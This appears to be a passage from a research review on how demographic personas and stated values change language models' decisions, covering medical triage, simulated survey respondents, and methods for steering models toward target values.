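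The models decided whether each patient should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points in the emergency set of 1,466 patients with a suspected stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. On 201 routine cases they often lowered it, by around 10 points. Calibration also improved in emergencies and worsened in routine care.

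A shift in the threshold for sending someone to hospital could produce both results. The medical roles made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points in one model. If a role changes 20 answers in every 100 from "routine" to "emergency", accuracy rises by 20 points when all those patients needed emergency care and falls by 20 when they all needed routine care, even though the model is no better at telling the two apart. Abdullahi and colleagues similarly describe personas as "behavioral priors", tendencies a model has before it processes the details of a case. Their data do not show how much of the gain came from the threshold shift alone.

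Telling the physician persona to be bold or cautious did not reliably control this threshold. The largest HuatuoGPT model chose emergency care in 72% of cases when told to be cautious and 69% when told to be bold, while MedGemma chose it in 85% and 87%, respectively. Part of the reason may be that "cautious" is ambiguous, since a doctor can be cautious about missing a stroke or about sending people to hospital unnecessarily. The ratio of needless escalations to missed emergencies also changed inconsistently. For MedGemma, it rose from 0.53 with the physician persona given neither instruction to 0.73 with the bold one, so boldness shifted its mistakes towards excessive care.

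The researchers tested safety with 466 patient questions designed to elicit harmful advice, misinformation or overconfident diagnoses. Three language models judged the replies and, on average, ranked those written in medical roles higher for safety, helpfulness and accuracy. But when the questions invited unlicensed medical practice, they rated the 70-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT safer and more helpful without a persona than as a physician. The judges' agreement on individual cases was little better than chance, with kappas between 0 and 0.1.

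Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, then compared pairs of replies without knowing which persona had produced them. When they were at least 50% confident, they preferred the medical role on safety 77.5% of the time. Their agreement was moderate (average kappa 0.43), but it was measured on only 16 replies. They reported low confidence in 95.9% of their answers about the quality of the reasoning behind triage decisions.

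Abdullahi and colleagues take the safety ratings as support for using language models as judges, which seems too generous. All three judges had agreed on each pair, and in half of the pairs they had preferred the non-medical reply. If the clinicians had shared the judges' preferences, they would have chosen the medical role about half the time, assuming that their confident answers were spread evenly over the pairs. They chose it 77.5% of the time, so they disagreed with all three judges fairly often.

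These results come from triage, which has reference answers, so they cannot show whether a medical role changes how a model weighs liberty against safety in a case like the psychiatric one. They do give a reason to check, because a role that lowers the threshold for emergency care might also lower the threshold for an involuntary hold, and a user could mistake that shift for expertise.

### Real differences or stereotypes?

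When a political persona moves a model's answer, the model may have learned a real difference between groups, or it may be exaggerating a stereotype. Both can be true, because many stereotypes inflate a difference that exists. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, measured the inflation by asking six older models where the Republican and Democratic parties stand on political issues and comparing the answers with those of people who identify with each party. Their formula for the Republican side is

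predicted average = Republican average + γ × (Republican average − Democratic average)

A γ of 0 means no exaggeration. If Republicans average 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3.5, GPT-4's γ of 0.89 means it would place Republicans at about 5.4. On the political questions, the models got the direction of the gap right but exaggerated its size more than people making the same guesses did. γ was between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models and 0.44 for people. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire the exaggeration was weaker, with a γ of 0.02 for Llama 2 and −0.33 for Llama 3 8B.

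Some of the apparent exaggeration on the political questions may be accurate, because the questions asked about a party, and a party's platform can be more extreme than its supporters' views. But that would also affect people's guesses, so it does not readily explain why the models went further than people did. The gap also depended on the prompt. When Jeoung and colleagues first explained to GPT-4 how stereotypes distort judgment, their index of exaggeration fell from 115 to 27, close to the 18 they calculated from the survey answers.

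This kind of exaggeration could explain the reversal, which overall strength could not. Suppose high status raises a character's chance of being spared by 9 points among one group of people and by 3 among another. Stretching the gap in both directions with a γ of 0.89 gives about +14 and −2, so two groups that both slightly favour high-status characters would appear to have opposite preferences. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that GPT-4o reversed a preference where the human subgroups did not.

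Their human baseline is good evidence that the reversal does not reflect the average views of the people in the Moral Machine data, but it is less informative about everyone else. According to *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests for models that simulate people, the data cover 492,921 volunteers from around the world. They found the website themselves, and reporting their politics or income was optional. A conservative in that sample might live in Brazil or Poland, while a model told to be conservative may well simulate an American.

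The experiment also forces a choice, so someone who thinks status should not matter must save one group or the other and has no way to say so. In *How morally egalitarian are we?*, Fleischfresser reports on later research suggesting that people are more egalitarian than the original results implied. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of people discussing a similar dilemma with an AI teammate, accordingly includes a rule that treats all lives equally. A model and a human subgroup could match on the forced choice and still differ on whether status should count at all.

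The human ratings in the debate study can show only that people were divided overall. The dataset does not record the raters' politics, age or country, so nobody can check whether libertarian-left people really blame the author less. Liu and colleagues note that their results resemble psychology findings, such as conservatives putting more weight on authority. But a model could produce that resemblance by repeating descriptions of conservatives from its training text, since a stereotype usually gets the direction of a real difference right.

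A small persona effect is just as hard to interpret. The age effect that Wu and Dreher measured in models might be smaller than the effect in people, or age might matter just as little to people. The published human data don't include individual ages, so the study cannot show which is true. It does show that models and people can reach the same verdict while interpreting the case differently. All five models rated a physician who reported fraud as more eager to help others than one who stayed silent, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, but people did not.

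The survey of psychiatrists by Lavie and colleagues is the closest thing to an expert baseline for the psychiatric case. If a model recommended far more holds when assigned the persona of a male psychiatrist than a female one, the survey would not support that gap, though it could have missed a modest difference between male and female psychiatrists.

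## Does a persona make the model answer like the people it describes?

A persona sometimes makes a model answer more like the people it describes, but not reliably, and it can also move the model's answers further from theirs. Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys and text-rating projects that record who took part, so it concerns members of the public giving opinions or judging tweets, comments and emails, not experts making ethical decisions.

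### Early tests on comments and tweets

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, ran the largest test of personas at the time, using 17 models that are now obsolete. The models labelled texts from seven datasets for toxicity, hate speech, sentiment or the writer's stance, with and without personas that combined gender, race, age, education and politics. Adding personas changed up to about 80% of a model's labels. Accuracy rose by up to 8 percentage points on some datasets and fell on others, and the models whose labels changed most were not the ones that improved most.

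The labels also depended heavily on wording. On one sentiment dataset, rephrasing the instruction without changing its meaning altered 35% of a model's labels when the prompt included a persona and 24% when it didn't. Much of the instability therefore came from the model's general sensitivity to wording.

The gains probably did not come from representing the raters. Only two of the seven datasets recorded who the raters were. For the other five, Beck and colleagues used profiles of raters from a different dataset, and accuracy still rose by up to 6 points. They also took a majority vote of the labels from several personas, which may cancel out some errors whoever the personas are. On the two datasets with real profiles, they gave InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, each rater's profile and asked it to predict that rater's label. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 44% for toxicity and from 34%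 to 37% for sentiment.

### Toward the group or away from it?

Accuracy against a single label cannot show whether a persona moves a model toward the group it names. Occhipinti and colleagues measured this directly in a study published in September 2026. They used 43,402 judgments by 971 people, who rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments or the politeness of workplace emails on five-point scales. They then had 23 open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, rate the same texts without a persona and with personas that stated one or two of gender, age, race and education. Where *s* is their similarity score based on the Earth Mover's Distance, the effect of a persona is

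Δs = *s*(model with persona, group) − *s*(model without persona, group)

A positive Δs means that the persona moved the model's ratings toward the group's, and a negative one that it moved them away.

For the Reddit comment that men and women rated differently but with the same average, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's ratings without a persona had a similarity of about 0.76 to the men's and 0.64 to the women's. A male persona raised the similarity to the men's ratings to 0.91 (a Δs of about +0.15), but a female persona raised the similarity to the women's only to 0.67. With the female persona, the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", the rating that two of the four women chose, and almost none on the harsher ratings that the other two chose.

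Without a persona, every model's ratings were closest to those of people with a college degree, and all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian ones. The average gap between a model's similarity to White raters and its similarity to Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones, equivalent to moving 36% and 19% of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale. There was almost no gap between men and women. The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because each text had only about six ratings, so a group's distribution for a text may come from one or two people. When Occhipinti and colleagues matched the groups on the number of raters, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models and most of the base ones.

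In instruction-tuned models, personas tended to make this default worse. They moved the models' ratings closer to those of White raters, men, and people with a college degree or only a high-school education, and further from those of Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest average loss was for Black raters, with a Δs of −0.033. On offensiveness alone it was −0.074, and for personas of Black women it was −0.087. On politeness, no minority group had a loss. Larger models gave better ratings overall, but personas were no more effective in them.

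The next table helps explain the losses. For each group, it shows how far the group's average rating is from the average of all raters and how far the corresponding persona moved the models' ratings, both as a percentage of the scale's length.

| Task and group | Real difference | Shift in base models | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: White | −1.8 | −7.0 | −2.6 |
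| Offensiveness: Black | +5.2 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| Offensiveness: Asian | −0.3 | −3.1 | +1.0 |
| Offensiveness: men | +0.6 | −4.4 | −0.4 |
| Offensiveness: women | +0.3 | −2.6 | +3.9 |
| Politeness: White | −0.1 | +5.4 | +5.1 |
| Politeness: Black | +2.8 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| Politeness: Asian | −2.7 | +4.7 | +2.9 |
| Politeness: men | +0.5 | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| Politeness: women | +0.1 | +2.9 | +0.9 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the Black persona exaggerated the difference by about half. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly like everyone else, yet the female persona made the instruction-tuned models rate comments as more offensive. Asian raters were the only group whose politeness ratings were clearly below average, but the Asian persona raised the models' ratings.

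A persona can also bring a model's ratings closer to a group's without capturing anything specific to that group. Without a persona, the models rated politeness too low, averaging 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people averaged 0.58. Personas tended to raise the ratings, and almost any increase brought them closer to every group's. Only 5 of the 11 personas moved the politeness ratings in the direction in which the group differed from other people.

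Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may cause the uneven effects, because personas improved 10 of 11 base models and, on average, helped every group. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, personas helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. This is a good comparison because it includes 11 pairs of models that differ only in their later training. But the base models' gains are weak evidence that they understood the groups. Without personas, these models rated the comments as too offensive, and most personas lowered their ratings, whether or not the group was more lenient than average. Tuning may mainly have changed whether personas generally raise or lower ratings.

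Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found even less effect on opinion questions. They gave two small models descriptions of US respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of social attitudes. Each description included up to eight attributes: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. The models then answered 31 of the survey's questions as each person. Adding personas changed the share of answers that exactly matched the respondent's own from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B. Neither change was statistically significant. Random guessing would have matched 27.3%.

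The effects on subgroups were uneven here too, but they did not follow the pattern in the text ratings. With personas, Qwen's matches with Black respondents rose from 35.2% to 36.8%, and its matches with White respondents from 40.3% to 40.7%. This narrowed the gap slightly, though Black respondents remained among the groups the model matched least well. The largest changes tended to be in very small groups, where chance has the most influence. Both models are small and one dates from 2023, so the study is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

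### Why a group average says little about one member

Demographics can reliably predict a difference between groups and still be nearly useless for predicting what one person will say. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60% of one and 40% of the other would hold a certain patient. Score a hold as 1 and a discharge as 0. The overall average is 0.5, and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average lies 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The share of the variance that group membership explains, which statisticians call eta-squared, is

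η² = variance between groups / total variance = 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04

The other 96% is disagreement within the groups. A survey of 1,000 people from each group would measure the 20-point gap to within about 4 points. Yet knowing someone's group would raise the chance of guessing their answer correctly only from 50% to 60%. Two members of the same group would agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two people chosen at random from the population.

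Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, calculated η² for real people and for four models given demographic personas. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the models' answers, they explained up to about 67%. With two equal groups and two answers, as in the example above, 1.5% would correspond to a gap of 12 percentage points and 67% to a gap of 82. For attitudes to gender roles, where politics matters more, the figures were about 10% for people and 60–69% for the models. Chen and colleagues simulated only about 100 respondents per question, and small samples inflate η² by chance, but probably by only a few percentage points, which is too little to explain the difference between the models and people.

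Predicting individuals' answers is a hard test for a persona, because even perfect knowledge of the groups would give only limited accuracy. As with majority scoring, a persona can also score higher by exaggerating how much a group agrees. In the example, always giving the group's majority answer is right for 60% of its members, while reproducing the 60–40 split is right for only 52%.

A fairer comparison is with a simpler method that has the same information. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. It was right 58.9% of the time on the US survey, and the best model only tied with it. On the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 17% to 25% for the models when asked for a single answer. The table needs real survey data, and people often turn to personas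 because they have none, but the comparison shows that the models were not extracting all the information in the demographics.

### How alike are people with the same demographics?

If demographics almost entirely determine a model's answers, personas with the same demographics should give nearly the same answers. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this in South Korea. The study gave GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, 640 personas, four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona also had a written life story, so the four differed. The questions came from two national surveys, on environmental policy and the low birth rate. Respondents picked a first and second choice from five to nine options.

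Two real people with the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 3.7% to 7.6% of the time, depending on the question. Two GPT-6-sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time, and two personas from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older model, did so 51% to 93% of the time. The life stories evidently did little to make the personas' answers differ.

Jang and colleagues simplified each question to two positions for most of their analysis. The personas' support for a position then differed from the real figure by 29 percentage points on average across demographic groups. In 110 comparisons of which group was more supportive, the personas matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference 10 times. Many of the real differences were small and therefore hard to predict, but the personas did no better on the 39 that exceeded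 5 points, matching the direction of 14 and reversing 19. Five other models, including Claude-Haiku-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1, had similar problems.

The choice of demographics may explain why models reversed group differences in the Korean study but exaggerated them in the US findings. American parties have well-known positions, so a model can guess the direction of a difference but overstate its size. There is no comparable stereotype about whether older Koreans prefer stricter environmental penalties to voluntary effort, and the model may have guessed wrong. Real people aged 60 and over supported penalties slightly more than people in their twenties, but the oldest personas supported them least. A second experiment in the same study supports this explanation. Jang and colleagues built personas from the records of 498 respondents to a 2017 poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, and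 this time they included party affiliation. When real groups differed by more than 5 points, the models usually identified the more supportive one.

The personas still got the overall level of support wrong. Among people on the real panel who took a side, 57% initially wanted to resume construction, while the figure for the six models ranged from 29% to 89%. The real panel studied the question and deliberated for three days, after which 59% favoured resuming. After three rounds of debate among the personas, however, all six models had a majority for halting construction. When the researchers had the same personas write without seeing anyone else's arguments, the results were within 9 points of those from the debates. A simulated debate is therefore poor evidence of how real people would change their minds. All six models correctly stated which way the real panel had decided when asked directly,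 so a lack of information does not explain the error.

### Stable differences instead of random ones

Adding randomness can make personas less uniform, but it also makes each persona's answers inconsistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, November 2026) documents both problems, with results for three families of models on three US political surveys. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers as in real people's. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among personas as among real people. The newest and most capable model in the study, GPT-6.1-Sol, exaggerated these patterns the most.

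Raising the temperature, telling the model to avoid party stereotypes, and giving each persona a backstory each weakened these correlations. On Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, they did so mainly by making each persona less consistent. Real respondents who answered the same questions ten days apart moved to the opposite side of the scale on 8.1% of answers, compared with 14.9% to 18.1% for personas with these remedies. A simulated survey repeated after ten days would therefore appear to show a large shift in opinion that never happened. Making the same personas consistent again brought the excessive correlations back.

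Bang and colleagues instead give each persona lasting reasons to differ from others in the same party. Their method has four steps.

1. They add random but fixed traits to the demographic profile. These are a level of interest in politics, the importance of six values such as tradition and security, and a position on each issue relative to the person's own party. Personas with little interest in politics depart from their party often, and those with a strong interest never do. This follows research showing that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold consistently to one ideology.
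2. They ask the model each survey question and record its probabilities for the possible answers.
3. They sharpen the probabilities so that a persona usually repeats its answer. Each probability *p* becomes proportional to *p*^(1/τ), with τ set at 0.15, which turns a 60–40 split within one persona into about 94–6.
4. They adjust the answers so that the totals for each party match published survey results, while keeping the personas in the same order along the scale.

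One resulting persona is a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. Compared with most people who share his general politics, he is somewhat more conservative on climate, noticeably more conservative on taxes, and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. Another Democrat with the same demographics would differ from those people in other ways, and each persona would keep its differences from one question to the next.

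On Qwen, these personas switched sides on 7.4% of answers, close to the 8.1% for people. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at the same level of consistency, theirs had the smallest error in the correlations between answers for both open models on all three surveys. On the first survey with Qwen, the error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the next-best method and 1.10 between two samples of real people. Placebo details such as hobbies and routines did not produce the same improvement, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the gain. On GPT-6.1-Sol, which does not provide the probabilities needed for step 3, the method did worse than the best alternative when the researchers adjusted the totals for each party.

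The method makes a simulated population more realistic, but it does not make any one persona more accurate, because the researchers draw the added traits at random. It also depends on published results for the questions being simulated, at least as overall totals and preferably broken down by party. It is therefore most useful for studying how opinions relate to one another once their totals are known, and it cannot show what an unstudied group thinks.

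### Where richer personas help

Personas give the best results when the model also gets the person's own earlier answers. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a long-running Dutch panel that repeatedly surveys the same households. They built personas from people's answers from before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers, with 500 people in each of two tasks. The simplest persona contained 34 background variables, including age, household composition, income bracket and how urban the person's area was. A second version added a summary of the person's earlier survey answers, written by GPT-5.4. Two further versions also included the earlier answers most relevant to each new question, matched either by shared words or by similar meaning.

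The table shows GPT-5.4's results on the panel's recurring questions about subjects such as health, work, religion and politics. The first column of figures is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the personas' answers and the real ones.

| What the model received | Divergence from real answers | Exact matches with the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.530 | 47.8% |
| Background variables | 0.375 | 50.7% |
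| Background and summary of past answers | 0.338 | 52.1% |
| The same, plus past answers with similar meaning | 0.306 | 53.1% |

The divergence fell by 42% overall, and results for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were similar. This helps anyone who wants to estimate how a population's answers will divide. About two-thirds of the improvement came from the background variables alone, and some of that may have little to do with the content of the personas. A model asked the same question 500 times tends to give the same answer, whereas 500 different profiles produce some variety whether or not each profile leads to the right answer. Giving each person someone else's profile would have shown how much of the improvement came from variety alone.

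The rise in exact matches is harder to explain that way, but it was only about 5 percentage points, even when the personas included years of a person's own answers. The personas did best on questions where most people agree and for people whose answers were typical. They also failed to reproduce which respondents resembled one another. Jia and colleagues grouped people by their real answers and personas by their simulated ones, and in nearly every setting the two groupings matched about as well as they would by chance. Accuracy was fairly even across gender, age and type of household, but the researchers did not report results by race, where the text-rating studies found the largest gaps.

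Other studies find that models do better with totals than with individuals. In the Korean surveys, stating four demographic characteristics reduced the average error in overall support from 41 percentage points to 30, and adding the life story left it at 31. Chen and colleagues found that asking a model directly for the percentage of people who would choose each answer helps. On the US survey, this gave a divergence of 0.011 to 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 when each persona gave a single answer. A model may be able to estimate roughly how a population divides even if it cannot simulate its members individually.

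### What can be inferred for experts?

None of these surveys or rating tasks involved experts making ethical decisions. A few studies have simulated experts, but they tested opinions within the experts' field, not decisions about patients. The study closest to ethical disagreement concerns philosophy, where informed people also disagree for reasons that more evidence may not settle. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) compared seven models with 277 professional philosophers and found that the simulated philosophers disagreed much less than the real ones. The models tended to give specialists in the same area of philosophy very similar views. Further training on preferred answers helped only partly, according to Bang and colleagues.

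*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It compares simulated physicists and philosophers of science with real ones on 30 statements about science. Average agreement with a statement differed between simulated and real experts by 8.4% for physicists and 8.9% for philosophers of science, with a largest gap of 21.4% among the philosophers. The two results are compatible, because a simulated profession can have about the right average on each statement while its members are too much alike. Simulated experts did worse in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which covers surveys of security specialists. Their answers matched those of real specialists only weakly and changed from one run to the next.

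A demographic persona is probably even less useful for predicting a psychiatrist's decision than a voter's opinion. Gender, race and age did not significantly predict admissions in Lavie and colleagues' survey, so a model whose decisions depended heavily on them would probably be introducing a false difference, as the instruction-tuned models did when they rated comments as women. Psychiatrists also share a training and a professional role, so a model might give them even more uniform answers than it gives members of the public.

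A simulated panel can also reproduce experts' overall vote while misrepresenting why they disagree. Suppose a researcher creates 25 psychiatrist personas, 18 conservative and 7 liberal, and every conservative recommends the hold while every liberal recommends discharge. The 18–7 vote would match the typical split among the physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study, with the same entropy and a divergence of zero. But the simulation would imply that politics decides the question and that psychiatrists with the same politics never disagree. Detecting this error would require comparing the personas with the individual votes and politics of real psychiatrists.

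## Do stated values steer a model better than demographics?

In experiments so far, stating a value changes a model's decisions more than stating a demographic characteristic does. But the tests of values are easier, because researchers wrote most of the cases so that each value clearly favours one option. Nearly all the evidence comes from invented triage cases, which ask who should get medical care first or how urgently a patient needs it. Only one study compared a model's decisions with a clinician's own choices.

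### Cases with a high and a low answer

Hu and colleagues built the Medical Triage Alignment dataset in 2024 for decisions that have no single right answer. Its 62 scenarios cover six decision-maker attributes.

| Attribute | What someone high in it tends to do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when an exception seems better | 3 |
| Fairness | Treat people alike, whatever their group, status or past actions | 6 |
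| Risk aversion | Prefer outcomes that vary less, even if the average is somewhat worse | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stay with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who acted well or were not to blame | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Do the most good for the group as a whole | 21 |

In one scenario, the only paramedic team in a rural area has loaded a wounded person into an ambulance with room for one patient. The team then learns that this patient is an armed robber, and that the clerk the robber shot is still inside the shop in equally serious condition. Driving off with the robber counts as high continuing care, and unloading the robber to take the clerk counts as low.

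Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled the options in their own scenarios as high or low, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. Interviews with triage experts helped the team choose the attributes, but the labels do not come from experts' votes on the scenarios.

Hu and colleagues steer a model by adding a paragraph about the attribute to its instructions. For high continuing care, they tell the model to favour patients already under treatment, even if switching might help more people. For low continuing care, they let it move resources to new patients when that could improve the overall result. They give the unconditioned model neither paragraph and ask it only to reason from medical knowledge.

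Alignment accuracy is the share of answers whose label matches the target. Hu and colleagues calculate it separately for high and low targets and combine the two figures in an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × high × low / (high + low)

A model that matches 80% of high targets and 20% of low ones scores 32 rather than the average of 50, so always leaning the same way earns a low score. Llama 2 13B scored 43.8 without an attribute in the prompt and 74.7 with one. It reached 84.3 when the researchers also combined ten answers in a weighted vote. With the same two steps, Mistral 7B rose from 42.1 to 81.5, but Falcon 7B stayed at about 42. All three models date from 2023.

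### Votes for and against

The vote extends self-consistency, a method that asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. In the weighted version, the model answers five times with the prompt for the target and five times with the prompt for its opposite. An option gains a point for each answer under the target prompt and loses one for each answer under the opposite prompt:

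score(option) = answers under target prompt − answers under opposite prompt

Suppose the target in the ambulance case is high continuing care. Under the high prompt, the model keeps the robber twice and takes the clerk three times. Under the low prompt, it takes the clerk all five times. Subtracting the low-prompt count from the high-prompt count gives keeping the robber a score of 2 − 0 = 2 and taking the clerk a score of 3 − 5 = −2. Keeping the robber therefore wins the vote, although most of the answers under the high prompt favoured the clerk.

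With two options and equal numbers of answers under each prompt, the method picks the option that appeared more often under the target prompt than under the opposite one. This cancels out a model's general preference for one option. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the improvement came from the negative votes. With one answer under the target prompt, Llama 2 13B matched 79.6% of high targets and 76.1% of low ones, and five such answers gave almost the same result. Adding five answers under the opposite prompt raised the figures to 83.0% and 86.4%. One answer under each prompt matched only 66.3% of high targets, perhaps because the scores tie at zero whenever the two answers agree.

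The same arithmetic exaggerates weak preferences. If the model discharges the psychiatric patient in one of five responses when the prompt stresses liberty, and in none when it stresses the opposite, the result of the vote is discharge. A psychiatrist who values liberty only a little more than most might still hold the patient. This does not matter when every target is either high or low, but it would for most real people, whose values fall somewhere in between.

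Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, tested an intermediate target by using the vote with GPT-5 and GPT-4 to choose insurance plans for three invented people with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. For each person, they subtracted the model's answers for the other two. This worked about as well as an older technique that looks up similar past cases, but the older technique did slightly better for the moderate person. This may be because a moderate person makes many of the same choices as a cautious or a bold one, and the vote counts those choices against the moderate person.

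### Demographic and value prompts side by side

Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison of the two kinds of prompt in *ALIGN*, which describes software for comparing ways to steer a model. They gave the same four models opinion questions from US surveys, with and without a demographic persona, and the triage scenarios, with and without a stated value. Each persona specified one characteristic: region (Northeast or South), education (college degree or less than high school), or income (high or low). The table shows average alignment accuracy as a percentage.

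| Model | Survey, no persona | Survey, persona | Triage, no value | Triage, stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.6 | 54.4 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 52.4 | 57.3 | 50.0 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.6 | 58.8 | 48.6 | 74.1 |

Demographic personas raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points, while stated values raised it by 15.7 to 25.5 points. The persona lowered accuracy in 5 of the 24 combinations of model and demographic group. The largest drop was for people earning $100,000 or more, for whom Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.4%.

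The triage baseline is 50% by construction, which is one reason the results don't show that values are several times as effective as demographics. Each scenario counts twice, once with the high option as the correct answer and once with the low option. Ravichandran and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable next word, so an unconditioned model gave the same answer both times and was right once, whatever its own values. The exception is Llama 3.3 70B, at 48.6%. Its answer to one fairness scenario matched neither target, probably because the scenario had a third option.

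Survey questions have no such baseline. If the most common answer is the same among rich and poor Americans, a model that never changes its answer can be right about both groups. When it is, adding a persona can't improve its answers and can make them wrong by introducing a false difference between the groups.

The prompts also contain very different amounts of information. The education persona specifies only that the model is a college graduate, while the prompt for high moral desert instructs it to favour patients such as "those injured while assisting others". In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Mistral 7B chose to treat the thief first when given no stated value, but with the high-desert prompt it chose the other person, who nearly fits the prompt's description. To answer as a college graduate, the model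 needs information about graduates' opinions that the prompt doesn't provide.

The triage averages are somewhat uncertain because some attributes have few scenarios. Each attribute has equal weight, so the three scenarios on protocol focus together count as much as the 21 on utilitarianism. Changing one answer on protocol focus moves a model's overall average by almost 3 points.

### The pull of the "high" option

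Models often follow a high target more readily than a low one. For *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) revised and enlarged the triage dataset because it was small and, in their view, contained frequent alignment errors. They used GPT-4o to write variations on the original scenarios and selected 200 of them by hand.

With no target level for an attribute, GPT-4o chose the high option in 85.5% of the new scenarios. When a short prompt named an attribute and asked for a high level of it, the model chose the high option 88% of the time, but when the prompt asked for a low level, it chose the low option only 22% of the time. GPT-4 scored 85.5% on high targets and 14.5% on low ones, an average of 50%, which a model could get by ignoring the target. Combining a fuller description of the attribute with step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on low targets to 47% but barely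 helped GPT-4. Naming a value may therefore not be enough to steer a model, even one that easily understands the word.

Safety training may explain part of this, because it could make a model less likely to follow Hu and colleagues' prompt for low fairness, which tells it to favour friends and people of high status. But the low option is not always the worse one. Treating the injured thief first counts as low moral desert, although most hospitals would probably regard it as ordinary good practice. GPT-4o may also have made the high options more attractive when it wrote the new scenarios.

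Chen and colleagues reduced the imbalance by splitting the decision into steps. The model lists the relevant facts, weights each by how much it matters to the stated value, drops those weighted below 0.3, and adds up scores for the rest. GPT-4o then matched 90.5% of high targets and 68% of low ones. Without the cutoff, accuracy on low targets fell to 30.5%. Much of the gain therefore came from excluding facts that matter little to the stated value.

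### Scoring the options before choosing

Real decision-makers hold several values at once, while the triage tests mostly specify one. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called few-shot comparative regression, which handles several attributes and does not let the model make the final choice.

1. For each attribute, the researchers give the model a definition and five similar questions whose answers already have scores. These examples work as a marking guide.
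2. The model sees all the options together and gives each one a score from 0 to 100 on that attribute, with a sentence of explanation.
3. A program divides the scores by 100 and collects them, so that each option has a list of numbers, one per attribute.
4. The program measures the straight-line distance from each option's list to the target's list and picks the closest option.

Suppose a model scores the involuntary hold at 0.8 for care and 0.1 for liberty, and discharge at 0.4 for care and 0.9 for liberty. For a target of 1.0 for care and 0.2 for liberty, the distances are:

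hold: √[(0.8 − 1.0)² + (0.1 − 0.2)²] = 0.22

discharge: √[(0.4 − 1.0)² + (0.9 − 0.2)²] = 0.92

The program chooses the hold. If the target is instead 0.6 for care and 0.8 for liberty, the hold is at a distance of 0.73 and discharge is at 0.22, so the program chooses discharge. The model does not need to score the options again, because only the target has changed.

Adams and colleagues tested the method on everyday moral questions from Reddit, such as whether to end a relationship amicably, and on a dataset that rates chatbot replies for qualities such as helpfulness and length. The labels for the moral questions came from crowdworkers' annotations, so they are evidence about the public's judgments, not experts'. With Llama 3.3 70B, the method chose the correct option for 58.9% of the moral questions and 68.4% of the chatbot replies. Describing the target in a prompt gave 54.8% and 57.2%,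 and random choice would give about 50%. The gain on the moral questions is modest given that the method took a small Llama model 131 seconds per question, compared with 8 seconds for a prompt. However, the method can reuse the same scores for all 117,649 possible targets on the moral questions.

The scoring method was about equally accurate whether every attribute in the target was high or every one was low, while the prompt did worse on the low target. Adams and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring method taking the final choice away from the model, which reduces the influence of the model's general preference for virtuous or helpful replies. Adding worked examples to the ordinary value prompt made little difference, so the examples alone do not explain the gain.

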